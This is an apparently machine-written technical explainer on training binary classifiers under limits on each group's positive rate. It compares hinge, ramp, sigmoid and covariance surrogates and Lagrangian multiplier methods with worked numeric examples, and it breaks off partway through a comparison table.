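# Training classifiers under limits on each group's positive rate: hinge and 0-1 methods, and whether the limits hold on validation and test data

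## What a limit on a group's positive rate asks of a classifier

A binary classifier is a program that sorts examples into two classes, positive and negative, such as loan applications to approve or turn down, or customers who will or will not receive a catalogue. Machine learning builds such a program from past examples, usually with the single aim of making few mistakes. Organisations that use classifiers often also want to control how many positives the classifier gives out and to whom. A bank may have to approve loans at similar rates for men and women. A retailer may have the money to print catalogues for only 10% of its customers. Both requirements limit the share of some group that the classifier marks positive, and a line of research, much of it from Google, builds such limits into training.

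Most classifiers use a scoring function f, which takes the description x of an example (such as an applicant's income and debts) and returns a number. The classifier marks the example positive if f(x) ≥ 0 and negative if f(x) < 0. The threshold of zero is only a convention, since moving it to 0.3 has the same effect as subtracting 0.3 from every score. The function's adjustable parameters, written θ, may be a handful of weights in a linear model or many millions in a neural network.

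The standard way to choose θ in training is empirical risk minimisation. Each training example has a label y, the answer recorded as correct. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) is large when the score f(x) favours the wrong label and small when it favours y. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over the training examples, usually plus a regulariser R(θ) that discourages extreme parameter values.

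Before training, practitioners split their data into three sets. They fit θ on the training set, then use the validation set to choose among candidates, such as models with different settings or snapshots of one model from different points in training. They use the test set for neither step, so the chosen classifier's results on it give a fair estimate of how it will do on new examples. The validation and test sets together make up the held-out data. A flexible model can memorise its training examples, so its training error rate alone is not a reliable guide to how it will do on new ones. Likewise, a classifier can meet a limit on a group's positive rate on the training set and break it on the test set.

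### The limit as a formula

The positive rate of a classifier on a set of examples D is the share of D that it marks positive:

> p+(D) = (number of examples in D with f(x) ≥ 0) / (number of examples in D)

The negative rate p−(D) is the rest, 1 − p+(D). Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, define a rate constraint as a limit on a weighted sum of such rates over chosen sets D₁, D₂ and so on:

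> Σₖ [ αₖ p+(Dₖ) + βₖ p−(Dₖ) ] ≤ κ

The weights αₖ and βₖ are non-negative numbers that the practitioner picks, and κ is the limit. The form covers floors and differences as well as ceilings on sums, because −p+(D) equals p−(D) − 1. For instance, the requirement that group B's rate fall no more than 0.02 below the overall rate is p+(D) − p+(B) ≤ 0.02, which can be rewritten with non-negative weights as p+(D) + p−(B) ≤ 1.02.

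With m such constraints, the training problem becomes:

> minimise over θ: the average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) over the labelled examples in D₀, plus R(θ)
>
> subject to: Σₖ [ αᵢₖ p+(Dᵢₖ) + βᵢₖ p−(Dᵢₖ) ] ≤ κᵢ, for i = 1, …, m

A classifier is feasible on a dataset if it meets all m constraints on that data. Training should return the feasible classifier with the least loss. The constraints can usefully be measured on datasets other than D₀, which supplies the loss. Rates are hard to constrain in training because they are based on counts, so they change in jumps and provide no gradient to follow.

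### A thousand applicants

Suppose a classifier judges 1,000 loan applicants, 600 from group A and 400 from group B. It approves 240 in A and 120 in B, so the overall approval rate is 36%. The bank wants no group's rate to fall more than 2 percentage points below the overall rate. Those 2 points are the slack, the amount by which a group's rate may differ from its target without breaking the constraint. The violation is the shortfall beyond the slack, p+(D) − p+(group) − 0.02, where p+(D) is the overall rate and p+(group) is the group's rate.

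| Group | People | Approved | Positive rate | Overall rate minus group rate | Violation after slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 240 | 0.40 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| B | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

A violation above zero means the classifier breaks the constraint, and one below zero means it meets the constraint with room to spare. Group A's violation is −0.06, so its positive rate could drop by 6 percentage points relative to the overall rate before reaching the limit. Published results often give only a classifier's largest violation over all its constraints, which here is +0.04. An average would mislead because it would let A's margin offset B's violation.

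The limit in the example works in only one direction. If the bank also wanted no group to rise more than 2 points above the overall rate, it would need a second pair of constraints, p+(group) − p+(D) ≤ 0.02. Group A would violate the new constraint by 0.02, and group B would satisfy it with 0.08 to spare. Requiring strictly equal rates means allowing zero slack in both directions. Cotter and colleagues advise leaving some room between the two bounds, because a larger set of permitted classifiers makes training by gradient steps more stable.

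The classifier can meet the limit either by approving more people in B or by approving fewer in A. Approving 27 more people in B, with no change in A, raises B's rate to 36.75% and the overall rate to 38.7%, a gap of 1.95 points, which is just within the limit. Withdrawing 40 approvals from A instead lowers the overall rate to 32%, exactly 2 points above B's unchanged 30%. The choice between these changes depends on the loss. So does the choice of which 27 people in B to approve, because the constraint depends only on the number of approvals in each group.

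The choice of comparison group also affects the size of a violation. B's positive rate is 10 points below A's but only 6 points below the overall rate, because the overall rate includes B. With two groups, a group's gap to the overall rate is its gap to the other group times the other group's share of the people, here 0.6 × 10. If a group makes up 90% of the data, a 20-point gap to everyone else becomes a 2-point gap to the overall rate. Writing the limit directly between the groups, as p+(A) − p+(B) ≤ 0.02, would double the violation in the example to +0.08. Cotter and colleagues still generally prefer constraints defined on larger sets, on the grounds that small sets carry a greater risk of overfitting and degenerate solutions.

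### Goals that fit the form, and what they cost in labels

Changing the sets and the weights produces quite different policies. In the table, G stands for any one group, s for the slack, and D[y=1] for the members of D with positive labels.

| Goal | Constraint for each group G | Does the constraint need labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Parity with the whole | p+(D) − p+(G) ≤ s | No |
| Minimum rate | p+(G) ≥ κ | No |
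| Maximum rate | p+(G) ≤ κ | No |
| No lost benefits | p+(G) ≥ G's positive rate under the classifier now in use | No, only the old classifier's decisions |
| Equal opportunity | p+(D[y=1]) − p+(G[y=1]) ≤ s | Yes |

Parity and equal opportunity are easy to confuse, but a classifier can approve too few people in one group under parity and too few in the other under equal opportunity. Suppose that, of the thousand applicants, 300 in A and 100 in B would repay a loan. The 240 approvals in A include 210 of these people, and the 120 approvals in B include 80. Among people who would repay, the classifier therefore approves 70% in A, 80% in B and 72.5% overall. With the same 2 points of slack, equal opportunity requires a rate of at least 70.5% in each group. A misses this by half a point, while B, which was short under parity, is well above it. Which of the two limits a bank should care about is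 a policy question.

Checking parity requires only each person's group and the classifier's decision. A bank can therefore compute its loss on a modest labelled set, perhaps one collected for convenience and unrepresentative, and impose the constraint on a much larger unlabelled set that resembles its real applicants. Equal opportunity can't be checked this way because it depends on who would have repaid, which a bank never learns about the people it turned down. Any flaws in the labels it does have also affect the constraint. Cotter and colleagues therefore find goals of this type most compelling when the data are fairly sampled and fairly labelled. Parity avoids the problem because it doesn't use labels, but this also means it doesn't account for real differences between the groups.

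### Slack that adds and slack that multiplies

The 2 points in the example are additive slack. A practitioner can also set the tolerance as a proportion, for example by requiring that B's rate be at least 80% of another rate. *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints* (Goh, Cotter and colleagues, 2016) writes its fairness constraints in this multiplicative way, as p+(A) ≥ κ p+(B), which is still a weighted sum of rates and so fits the general form. The US four-fifths rule is a familiar limit of this type. It comes from 1978 employee-selection guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission proposes to rescind. By October 2026 the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Among the thousand applicants, B's 30% rate is 75% of A's rate, which falls short of an 80% floor, but 83% of the overall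 rate, which meets it.

Multiplicative slack has a flaw that additive slack lacks, because the gap it allows grows with the overall rate. Cotter and colleagues give the clearest case. Suppose no group's false positive rate (the share of truly negative people whom the classifier wrongly marks positive) may exceed 125% of the overall rate. If the overall rate is 8%, the ceiling is 10%, so a group at 11% breaks the limit. If the classifier gets worse for everyone, so that the overall rate is 16% and the group's is 19%, the ceiling rises to 20% and the classifier complies. The gap is still 3 points, and twice as many people suffer the error. Training will produce this result whenever it adds less to the loss than lowering the group's rate would. With additive slack of 2 points, both versions break the limit.

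Cotter and colleagues report from experience that, for "many constraints", additive slack leads to reasonable solutions more often than multiplicative slack, but they offer no controlled comparison. Low rates are an argument for multiplicative slack. If a programme accepts 3% of applicants overall, 2 points of additive slack would let a group's rate fall to 1%, a third of the average, while a floor of 80% of the average would hold it at 2.4%. The size of an additive slack should therefore depend on the overall rate, and anyone who prefers multiplicative slack should watch the overall rate for drift.

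### Why not simply add a penalty?

Deep learning practitioners more often influence a rate by adding a penalty to the loss than by imposing a constraint. The penalty is a term c·g(θ), where g measures the unwanted quantity and the coefficient c sets its weight, and training then proceeds as usual. Cotter and colleagues object that the coefficient has no meaning by itself. A requirement of 80% recall in India (that the classifier find 80% of the actual positives there) means the same thing whether there is one such requirement or a hundred, but a hundred penalty coefficients must be tuned together because they all interact.

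Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, give a small problem in which no penalty coefficient works. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. Cosine falls as sine rises, so the best permitted point is exactly at the limit, x = arcsin ε. The penalised version minimises cos x + c·sin x. That curve arches upward in the middle whatever the value of c, so its lowest point is always at one end of the interval. For c below 1 the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1 and the limit is broken. For c above 1 it is at 0, where sin x is 0 and the limit holds, but cos x is at its largest. At c = 1 the two ends tie. When the objective and the constraints are convex (bowl-shaped), a correct coefficient is guaranteed to exist under standard conditions, although nobody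 knows it in advance. That guarantee does not cover neural networks.

Ramirez and colleagues also ran a test closer to this section's subject than the contrived curve, which does not show how often this happens to real classifiers. They trained a binary classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70%, a smooth quantity related to the positive rate. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spread over six orders of magnitude. None brought the average within a percentage point of the target: the 14 smallest left it at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then adjusted the coefficient during training, raising it while the model broke the limit and lowering it while the model had room to spare, and used the same 20 values as the step size. Fifteen of these step sizes hit the target, with an accuracy of 84%, compared with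 74% for the fixed coefficient that came closest. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a fixed coefficient that works. The result is best read as evidence of how much work it takes to tune the coefficient, since every trial is a full training run.

Their remaining argument is about accountability, and it may be the most persuasive one for limits that come from a law or a budget. To relax a constraint from 2 points to 5, somebody has to change a stated number, and others can see and contest the change. Lowering a penalty coefficient also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning. This advantage disappears when there is no stated number, only a wish for somewhat more even rates, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty then describes the problem better.

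### Limits that no classifier can meet

A constrained problem may have no solution, whereas a penalty always yields some compromise. Suppose the bank with the thousand applicants requires an approval rate of at least 30% in each group and, for budget reasons, at most 25% overall. No classifier can meet both requirements, because the overall rate is an average of the two group rates and so cannot be lower than both. Other conflicts are harder to spot in advance. If a group's members are hard to classify, the minimum accuracy required for that group may be higher than any model of the chosen type can reach, and the practitioner may learn this only by trying. Goh and colleagues gave a similar warning about constraints that force a classifier to get particular embarrassing examples right, which they said "should be used with extreme care".

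A parity limit by itself can always be met by a model that can give all examples the same score, because a classifier that approves everyone, or no one, has the same positive rate in every group. Meeting the limit is therefore little evidence that a classifier is useful unless its error rate is also known.

When a limit can't be met, training with a self-adjusting coefficient tends to make that visible. The coefficient rises as long as the model breaks the constraint, and Ramirez and colleagues note that if it never stops rising, that often signals an impossible constraint. Someone then has to decide which requirement to loosen. A fixed penalty avoids this inconvenience, but only by trading the requirement away without warning the user.

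### Where the approach comes from

The oldest related method is Neyman-Pearson classification, which minimises the share of positive examples that a classifier misses while keeping its false positive rate under a limit. In 2007 Mann and McCallum targeted the positive rate itself. They knew roughly what share of examples belonged to each class, and they added a penalty, in the sense above, that pulled the model's average scores towards those shares. In 2016 Goh and colleagues grouped fairness, budgets and several other goals as "dataset constraints". Their algorithm handled only linear classifiers and slowed down with more than a handful of constraints. Two years later Cotter and colleagues renamed these "rate constraints" and extended the method to neural networks and other nonlinear models. The Journal of Machine Learning Research published that work in 2019.

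## Replacing a count with a function that has gradients

Training usually improves a classifier in small steps that follow a gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes when each parameter in θ changes slightly. A positive rate has no useful gradient. For example, if four applicants have scores of −2, −0.5, −0.2 and 3, only the last score is at or above zero, so the positive rate is 25%. Changing the model's intercept adds a constant b to every score. The rate stays at 25% for every b from −3 to just under 0.2, then jumps to 50% at 0.2, to 75% at 0.5 and to 100% at 2. The slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them. The same is true for the other parameters, because a tiny change in θ almost never moves a score across zero. With more applicants, the jumps become smaller and more frequent, but the rate is still flat between them.

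Training therefore needs a surrogate, a function of the score that has useful slopes and roughly tracks the count. The surrogate replaces the 0-1 loss, or indicator, which is 1 if f ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The average of the 0-1 loss over a set of examples is exactly the positive rate, although published tables list "0-1" methods next to "hinge" methods as if they were rival approximations. The "0-1" methods of Cotter and colleagues still take the model's gradients from a surrogate. They use the exact rate only to adjust the weights on the constraints, which requires no gradient.

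Here are the four applicants again, with three common surrogates beside the true count:

| Score f | 0-1 loss | Hinge | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.38 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Average | 0.25 | 1.325 | 0.325 | 0.47 |

The hinge gives a positive rate of 132.5%, and the sigmoid gives nearly twice the true rate. The classifier meets a 30% ceiling when its positives are counted directly, but exceeds it under all three surrogates. These differences come from the surrogates' formulas. The last row covers a fourth surrogate, the covariance, which uses the raw score and applies only to comparisons between groups.

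| Surrogate | Replaces the indicator with | Never below the true positive rate? | Convex? | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 + f) | Yes | Yes | One confident positive can count as several |
| Ramp | max(0, min(1, ½ + f)) | No | No | Scores between −½ and ½ count as fractions, and scores outside that range have no slope |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + e^(−f)) | No | No | Every score counts as a fraction, close to ½ near the threshold |
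| Covariance | f | No | Yes | It compares average scores, not the number of scores above zero |

Convexity matters because standard methods can reliably find the best solution of a convex problem. The table describes each function in terms of the score. Convexity in the score carries over to the parameters only if the score is linear in them, so it does not carry over for a neural network.

### A minimum rate has a workable hinge version

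Suppose a classifier must mark at least 80% of a set D positive, which means that its negative rate may be at most 20%. The mirror-image hinge, max(0, 1 − f), is never below the indicator of a negative decision. The hinge version of the limit is therefore:

> mean over D of max(0, 1 − f) ≤ 0.2

A classifier can always meet the hinge limit, because scores of at least 1 for everyone make the left side zero. Any classifier that meets the hinge limit also meets the real one, because the hinge value is never less than the negative rate. The same holds for a ceiling, with scores of −1 or below.

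The hinge version also rules out many classifiers that comply with the limit. If everyone scores 0.1, the positive rate is 100%, but the hinge average is 0.9, far above the limit of 0.2. Multiplying all the scores by ten lowers the average to zero without changing any decision. The four applicants show the opposite problem. To satisfy the hinge version of a 30% ceiling and keep its one approval, the classifier would have to cut that applicant's score from 3 to 0.2, just above the cutoff for approval, and push the other three down to −1 or below.

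### Parity has a hinge version that no classifier can meet

Parity compares two rates. Suppose no group's positive rate may exceed the overall rate by more than a slack s, so that p+(G) − p+(D) ≤ s for each group G. An upper bound on the difference needs an upper bound on p+(G) and a lower bound on p+(D). Writing −p+(D) as p−(D) − 1 and putting a hinge in place of each rate gives:

> h(G) = mean over G of max(0, 1 + f) + mean over D of max(0, 1 − f) − 1 ≤ s

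No classifier can satisfy this for every group at any slack below 1. The following derivation comes from none of the cited papers, but it is short. Suppose that each member of D belongs to exactly one group, and average h(G) over the groups, weighting each group by its share of D. The group means combine into a mean over everyone:

> weighted average of h(G) = mean over D of [ max(0, 1 + f) + max(0, 1 − f) ] − 1

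The bracket is at least (1 + f) + (1 − f) = 2 for any score f. The weighted average is therefore at least 1, so h(G) is at least 1 for at least one group. This means no classifier can meet the hinge version of parity with a slack below 1. A slack of 1 allows a gap of 100 percentage points, a limit that the true rates of any classifier already meet. Reversing the limit, so that no group may fall too far below the overall rate, swaps the two hinges and gives the same result.

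As a check, suppose the bank with 600 applicants in group A and 400 in group B applies its limit only to group B, so that B's positive rate can be at most 2 points below the overall rate. A classifier can meet the hinge version of this limit by giving everyone in B a score of 1 and everyone in A a score of −1, which approves all of B and nobody in A. The value for B is 0.8 + 0 − 1 = −0.2, which is below 0.02. The value for A is 0.8 + 2 − 1 = 1.8, and the average of the two values, weighted 40% for B and 60% for A, is exactly 1.

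Other convex functions have the same problem. Any convex surrogate φ that is never below the indicator has φ(0) ≥ 1, and by convexity φ(f) + φ(−f) is at least 2φ(0), so the sum is again at least 2. The square (1 + f)² and the exponential e^f therefore also fail if φ(f) replaces one rate and φ(−f) replaces the other.

One alternative is to use the same hinge for both rates and limit the difference between the hinge means. This limit is easy to meet, because giving everyone the same score makes the difference zero. But subtracting a convex function makes the limit non-convex, and the difference in hinge means no longer bounds the difference in positive rates. Suppose all four members of one group score 0.5, while another group has one score of 5 and three of −1. Both groups have a hinge mean of 1.5, so the surrogate gap is zero, but their positive rates are 100% and 25%.

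### What the literature found about paired hinges

*Fairness-aware Classification* (Zhang, Wu and Wu, 2018) tries to keep the problem convex by using a different surrogate for each direction of parity between two groups. It uses the hinge for the limit on one side and a concave function, min(1, f), for the limit on the other. The concave function is the mirrored hinge again. By the argument above, the two surrogate gaps add up to at least 2, so they cannot both be below 1.

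Zhang and colleagues recognised that meeting a surrogate limit is not the same as meeting the real one, and said that nobody had considered this problem before. They illustrated it with a surrogate based on average distance from the decision boundary. On one small dataset the surrogate gap was 0 while the true gap was 0.25, and on another the true gap was 0 while the surrogate gap was 0.5. To fix this, they shifted the surrogate thresholds by amounts calculated from the data, so that any classifier meeting the shifted limits would provably have a true gap within the requested range.

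Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, checked whether any classifier could meet those shifted limits. On a toy dataset, no linear classifier could meet them with the same slack in both directions, for any slack up to 1.13. When the limit allowed no gap in one direction, no linear classifier could meet it with a slack of up to 1.95 in the other. A true gap can't exceed 1, so the guarantee covered no useful case. This is the closest published counterpart to the derivation above, though they present it as an example on one dataset.

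Zhang and colleagues nevertheless reported smaller gaps than two earlier methods on two census datasets, Adult and Dutch. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year in Adult, and whether a person has a high-income occupation in Dutch. They varied the gap by adjusting the thresholds. Their results suggest that paired hinges can push a classifier towards parity, but they do not restore the guarantee at a useful slack.

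### Comparing average scores

The covariance constraint, which Zafar and colleagues introduced, avoids the impossibility by asking for much less. Let zᵢ be 1 if example i belongs to one group and 0 if it belongs to the other, and let z̄ be the average of z. The constraint keeps this quantity close to zero:

> (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄) f(xᵢ)

The covariance between group membership and the classifier's score equals the difference between the two groups' average scores times the product of the two groups' shares of the data. *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) states this as a theorem. For a linear model, a limit on this covariance is a linear constraint, which is about the easiest kind to impose.

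Two groups can have the same average score but very different shares of people above the threshold. Suppose the threshold is zero, group A has scores of 1, 1, 1 and −3, and group B has scores of −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both averages are zero, so the covariance between group and score is zero, but the classifier approves 75% of A and 25% of B. Raising the intercept by 2 adds 2 to every score. The covariance stays at zero, but B's rate rises to 100% while A's stays at 75%. Lohaus and colleagues proved that, in general, the covariance does not depend on the intercept. This is a serious defect because changing the intercept is the simplest way to change a model's positive rate.

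*Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (Olfat and Aswani, 2017) derives the same constraint in a different way. If every score lies between −M and M, then 1 + f/M is never below the indicator, and −f/M is never below the indicator's negative. Substituting these bounds into a parity limit with slack s requires the difference in average scores to be at most M(s − 1). This bound is negative for any s below 1, so no classifier can meet the requirement in both directions. Olfat and Aswani absorb M into a single setting that controls how strict the constraint is, so the setting has no fixed relation to a gap in rates. The hinge version of parity has the same structure because, when all scores lie between −1 and 1, h(G) is exactly 1 plus the group's average score minus the overall average.

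A few extreme scores can dominate an average. In *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) trained logistic classifiers under the covariance constraint and looked for scores far from the threshold. These outliers made up 7.6% of the test examples in Adult, 5.1% in COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, used to predict reoffending) and 0.8% in Bank Marketing (whether a bank's client will take out a term deposit). Almost all received positive decisions, so they pulled the averages in one direction.

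Bendekgey and Sudderth (2021) showed in *Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* that adding a single point can sharply reduce the accuracy of a classifier trained with the linear surrogate. On a small synthetic dataset, an unconstrained classifier had 89% accuracy and a gap of 33 points. Training with the linear surrogate cut the gap to 3 points at 74% accuracy. They then added one example at coordinates (1000, 1000), which the unconstrained model already classified correctly. With the linear surrogate, the gap was still 3 points, but accuracy fell to 53%.

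Bendekgey and Sudderth also proved that minimising the loss plus a weight λ times the surrogate gap can fail if the surrogate has no lower bound. Above a critical λ, changing a single parameter can drive the total towards minus infinity. On Adult, the feature marking protective-service occupations produces this effect once λ exceeds about 0.066. Only 4% of the examples have that feature, so the failure is hard to detect from the model's accuracy. They add that the problem is worse with neural networks, which can learn a feature that greatly lowers the surrogate gap but hardly changes the true one.

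Lohaus and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a flexible kernel-based classifier on 1,000 examples from Adult, varying its complexity and the strictness of the covariance limit. The limit affected the true gap only when heavy regularisation kept the model simple. A flexible model can satisfy the limit by moving the scores of a few examples while leaving nearly all of its decisions unchanged. The covariance limit is therefore defensible for simple linear models if someone checks the resulting rates, but it is a poor choice for more flexible models.

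### Goh and colleagues' ramp procedure

Capping the surrogate stops extreme scores from counting several times. Goh and colleagues used the ramp, which rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of −½ to 1 at a score of ½. If a classifier marks each example positive at random, with probability equal to the ramp's value, its expected positive rate is exactly the ramp's average. The applicant with a score of −0.2 would be approved 30% of the time.

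The ramp isn't convex, so Goh and colleagues replaced it with a series of convex problems:

1. Start with a linear classifier that meets every constraint under the ramp.
2. Look at each example's current score. If the score is ½ or below, replace the ramp with the hinge max(0, ½ + f). If it is higher, replace the ramp with the constant 1. Use mirror-image replacements for negative rates.
3. Solve the resulting convex problem to get a new classifier.
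4. Return to step 2 with the new classifier's scores, and repeat.

Neither replacement is ever below the ramp, and the chosen one equals the ramp at the current score. The current classifier is thus still feasible in the new problem, and any classifier feasible there is also feasible under the ramp. Therefore, no round can break a constraint or make the objective worse. For step 3, Goh and colleagues searched over weights on the constraints in an outer loop. With those weights fixed, the problem becomes a support vector machine with weighted examples, which existing software can solve efficiently.

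Requiring parity does not make the constraints impossible to satisfy here. At the current scores, an example's contributions to the positive and negative rates add up to exactly 1, whereas with ordinary hinges they add up to at least 2. The sum is smaller because the hinge in step 2 only has to stay above the ramp, and it is only ½ at a score of zero.

The procedure needs a feasible starting point, which is easy to find for parity (give everyone the same score) but may be hard for a mixture of requirements. The final classifier depends on that starting point. The guarantee covers only the randomised classifier, not the ordinary rule of approving scores of zero or above. If 100 applicants all score −0.1, the randomised classifier approves 40 of them on average, while the ordinary rule approves none.

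### Making the sigmoid steeper

The sigmoid has no corners or flat stretches, which suits gradient training, and most neural network software already includes it. But it misjudges rates in the same way as the ramp. Cooper's *Linear classification with rate constraints*, a worked example from a software library for constrained training, requires a linear classifier to assign at least 70% of 400 synthetic points to one class. The classifier assigned only 66% when the constraint used the average predicted probability from the sigmoid instead of the exact share. It reached 70% when training used the exact share to adjust the constraint's weight and still used the sigmoid for the gradients.

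Multiplying the score by a constant before applying the sigmoid brings the result closer to the count. For the four applicants, a factor of 10 lowers the sigmoid average from 0.47 to 0.28, and a factor of 50 gives 0.25, the true rate to two decimal places. But with a factor of 50, the slope at a score of −0.5 drops from 0.24 to less than a billionth. An applicant with that score then has practically no influence on the next training step, which is the problem surrogates are supposed to solve.

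Yao and colleagues tested a steeper sigmoid on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing with linear classifiers. It gave smaller true gaps than the unbounded surrogates (linear, hinge and the log-sigmoid, a smooth relative of the hinge), and its results varied less between runs. They warned that too steep a curve makes training harder. They also proposed a correction that works with any surrogate. It multiplies one group's surrogate values by a factor, which is recalculated throughout training so that the surrogate gap matches the true gap. The correction improved results with the unbounded surrogates but sometimes made classifiers trained with the bounded ones slightly less fair.

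Khatti and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of how a surrogate's steepness affects whether the classifier meets the requested limit. They trained small neural networks on Adult and on records of law students, requiring each group's positive rate to be at least a fraction δ of the other's. They used two surrogates, the sigmoid and a "smoothed step", which is the ramp that Goh and colleagues used in 2016 with its corners rounded off. They compared the δ they requested with the δ that the trained classifier achieved on the training data. The ordinary sigmoid missed by a wide margin and the smoothed step came close. With scores multiplied by 50, which steepens both surrogates, both matched the request tightly.

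They found no sign that the steep curves made training harder. Their main experiments used the whole training set at every step and an optimiser designed for hard constraints, so the result may not carry over to large networks trained on small batches. On the Adult dataset with δ at 0.8, the classifier was 81.4% accurate, and its true violation was zero to four decimal places.

A simple bound shows why steepness helps. If every surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1, on the correct side, then each group's surrogate rate is within γ of its true rate, and the true gap exceeds the surrogate gap by at most 2γ. Khatti and colleagues state a tighter bound, with γ in place of 2γ, but it fails when one group's values are all 1 − γ and the other's are all γ, because the surrogate gap is then 1 − 2γ and the true gap is 1. For small gaps the discrepancy is minor. The condition on surrogate values is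 hard to guarantee, because a classifier with many scores near zero does not satisfy it and the constraint does not force scores away from zero.

### Letting the true rate decide

A loose surrogate can still be useful if training uses it only to decide which way to change the classifier, and uses the true rate to decide how far. Lohaus and colleagues' fix, SearchFair, does this. It adds a convex surrogate gap to the loss with a weight λ, trains a classifier, and measures its true gap. If one value of λ favours one group and another value favours the other, then under mild conditions some value in between gives a gap of exactly zero. SearchFair finds it by repeatedly halving the interval. The surrogate can even be the hinge that is impossible to satisfy as a constraint, because here it only has to move the classifier in the right direction.

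On six datasets, SearchFair brought the parity gap close to zero, and only an earlier method by Cotter and colleagues, which also uses exact rates, matched it. The covariance methods did reasonably well with simple models on some datasets and poorly with flexible ones. On Adult, however, SearchFair and the other successful methods reached parity by learning a nearly constant classifier, which gives almost everyone the same answer.

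Bendekgey and Sudderth object that the search depends on finding two values of λ that favour opposite groups, and that some surrogates provide no such pair. An unbounded surrogate may break down before the true gap changes sign. They prefer to raise λ gradually and monitor the true gap until it falls within the limit, if it ever does. To make this safer, they propose bounded or better-behaved surrogates, including the sigmoid and a combination of log-sigmoids that provably never goes to minus infinity. In the synthetic example with the added outlier, that combination kept accuracy at 74% and the gap at 3 points. Both approaches involve training several models, but they measure the true gap, which is what the limit restricts.

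### A constraint on the training weights

A surrogate can also be less directly tied to the classifier's decisions. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses boosting, which builds a classifier from many simple rules and trains each new rule with extra weight on the examples that earlier rules got wrong. Its method, FairProj, adjusts those weights before training each rule. For equal opportunity, it requires the total weight on positive examples in one group to be within a slack of the total in the other. This constraint applies only to the training weights, not to the classifier's predictions. Asiaee and Aryan acknowledge this and claim no guarantee for the finished classifier.

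The results depend heavily on the dataset. On Adult, ordinary boosting was 85.4% accurate, but the share of actual high earners it identified differed by 18.5 points between the sexes. FairProj with a slack of 0.25 reduced the difference to 4.3 points and accuracy to 81.1%. On COMPAS, the same slack had no effect because the ordinary training weights already satisfied the constraint, and the gap between racial groups stayed at 18.8 points. Tightening the slack to 0.10 lowered the gap only to 16.9 points.

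A comparison method that constrains the predictions themselves brought the gap to zero on Adult, at 76.1% accuracy. Each figure was the same to three decimal places across all ten random splits of the data, so the classifier seems to give everyone the same prediction.

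## Enforcing the limits with multipliers

SearchFair, described in the previous section, finds the right weight for a surrogate by training a classifier several times and measuring the true gap after each run. A multiplier is a non-negative weight on one constraint that the training program adjusts within a single run, like the self-adjusting coefficient in Ramirez and colleagues' test. The adjustment depends on whether the constraint is broken. The Hinge method uses the hinge both to check this and to compute the model's gradients. The 0-1 method also computes gradients from the hinge, but it updates the multiplier by counting the classifier's positive predictions.

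### Training as a game

Write g₀(θ) for the loss and gᵢ(θ) for the violation of constraint i, so that gᵢ(θ) ≤ 0 means the classifier meets it. The Lagrangian combines them into one quantity:

> L(θ, λ) = g₀(θ) + λ₁ g₁(θ) + … + λₘ gₘ(θ)

Researchers describe training on this quantity as a game between two players, which are update rules in the same program. The model player adjusts θ to reduce L, and the multiplier player adjusts λ to increase it. If the classifier violates constraint i, raising λᵢ increases L, so λᵢ grows until fixing the violation lowers L. If the classifier meets the constraint with room to spare, the λᵢ that maximizes L is zero. A pair (θ, λ) is a pure Nash equilibrium if neither player can do better by changing only its own variable, and the θ in such a pair solves the constrained problem. An equilibrium of this kind exists under general conditions when the loss and the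 constraints are convex.

The Lagrangian suits training on small random batches because it is a weighted sum of averages, and a batch gives an unbiased estimate of an average. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan (2018), in *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization*, contrast this with a penalty on the largest violation, which applies only when that violation is above zero. Checking this requires a pass over the whole dataset. Batch estimates can still be very noisy for small groups. A batch of 100 contains about ten members of a group that makes up 10% of the data, so changing one decision changes the group's estimated rate by about 10 percentage points.

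The 0-1 method uses a surrogate only for the model player, because only the slope of L with respect to θ requires a gradient of gᵢ. The slope with respect to λᵢ is gᵢ(θ) itself, which the program can find by counting. Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan credit Seungil You, a co-author of the longer study by Cotter and colleagues, with first asking whether one could relax the constraints for the model player alone.

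### One round of each method

The four applicants from the previous section have scores of −2, −0.5, −0.2 and 3, and the limit is a positive rate of at most 30%. Suppose the applicant at −2 would default and the other three would repay. The loss is the average of max(0, 1 − f) for those who would repay and max(0, 1 + f) for the one who would not. To keep the arithmetic short, training changes only the intercept b, which starts at zero. The multiplier starts at 0.5, and both step sizes are 0.1.

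| Step | Hinge method | 0-1 method |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the loss in b | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Slope of the hinge constraint in b | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Combined slope, −0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 | −0.125 | −0.125 |
| New intercept | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Violation used for the multiplier | 1.325 − 0.30 = +1.025 | 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05 |
| New multiplier | 0.6025 | 0.495 |

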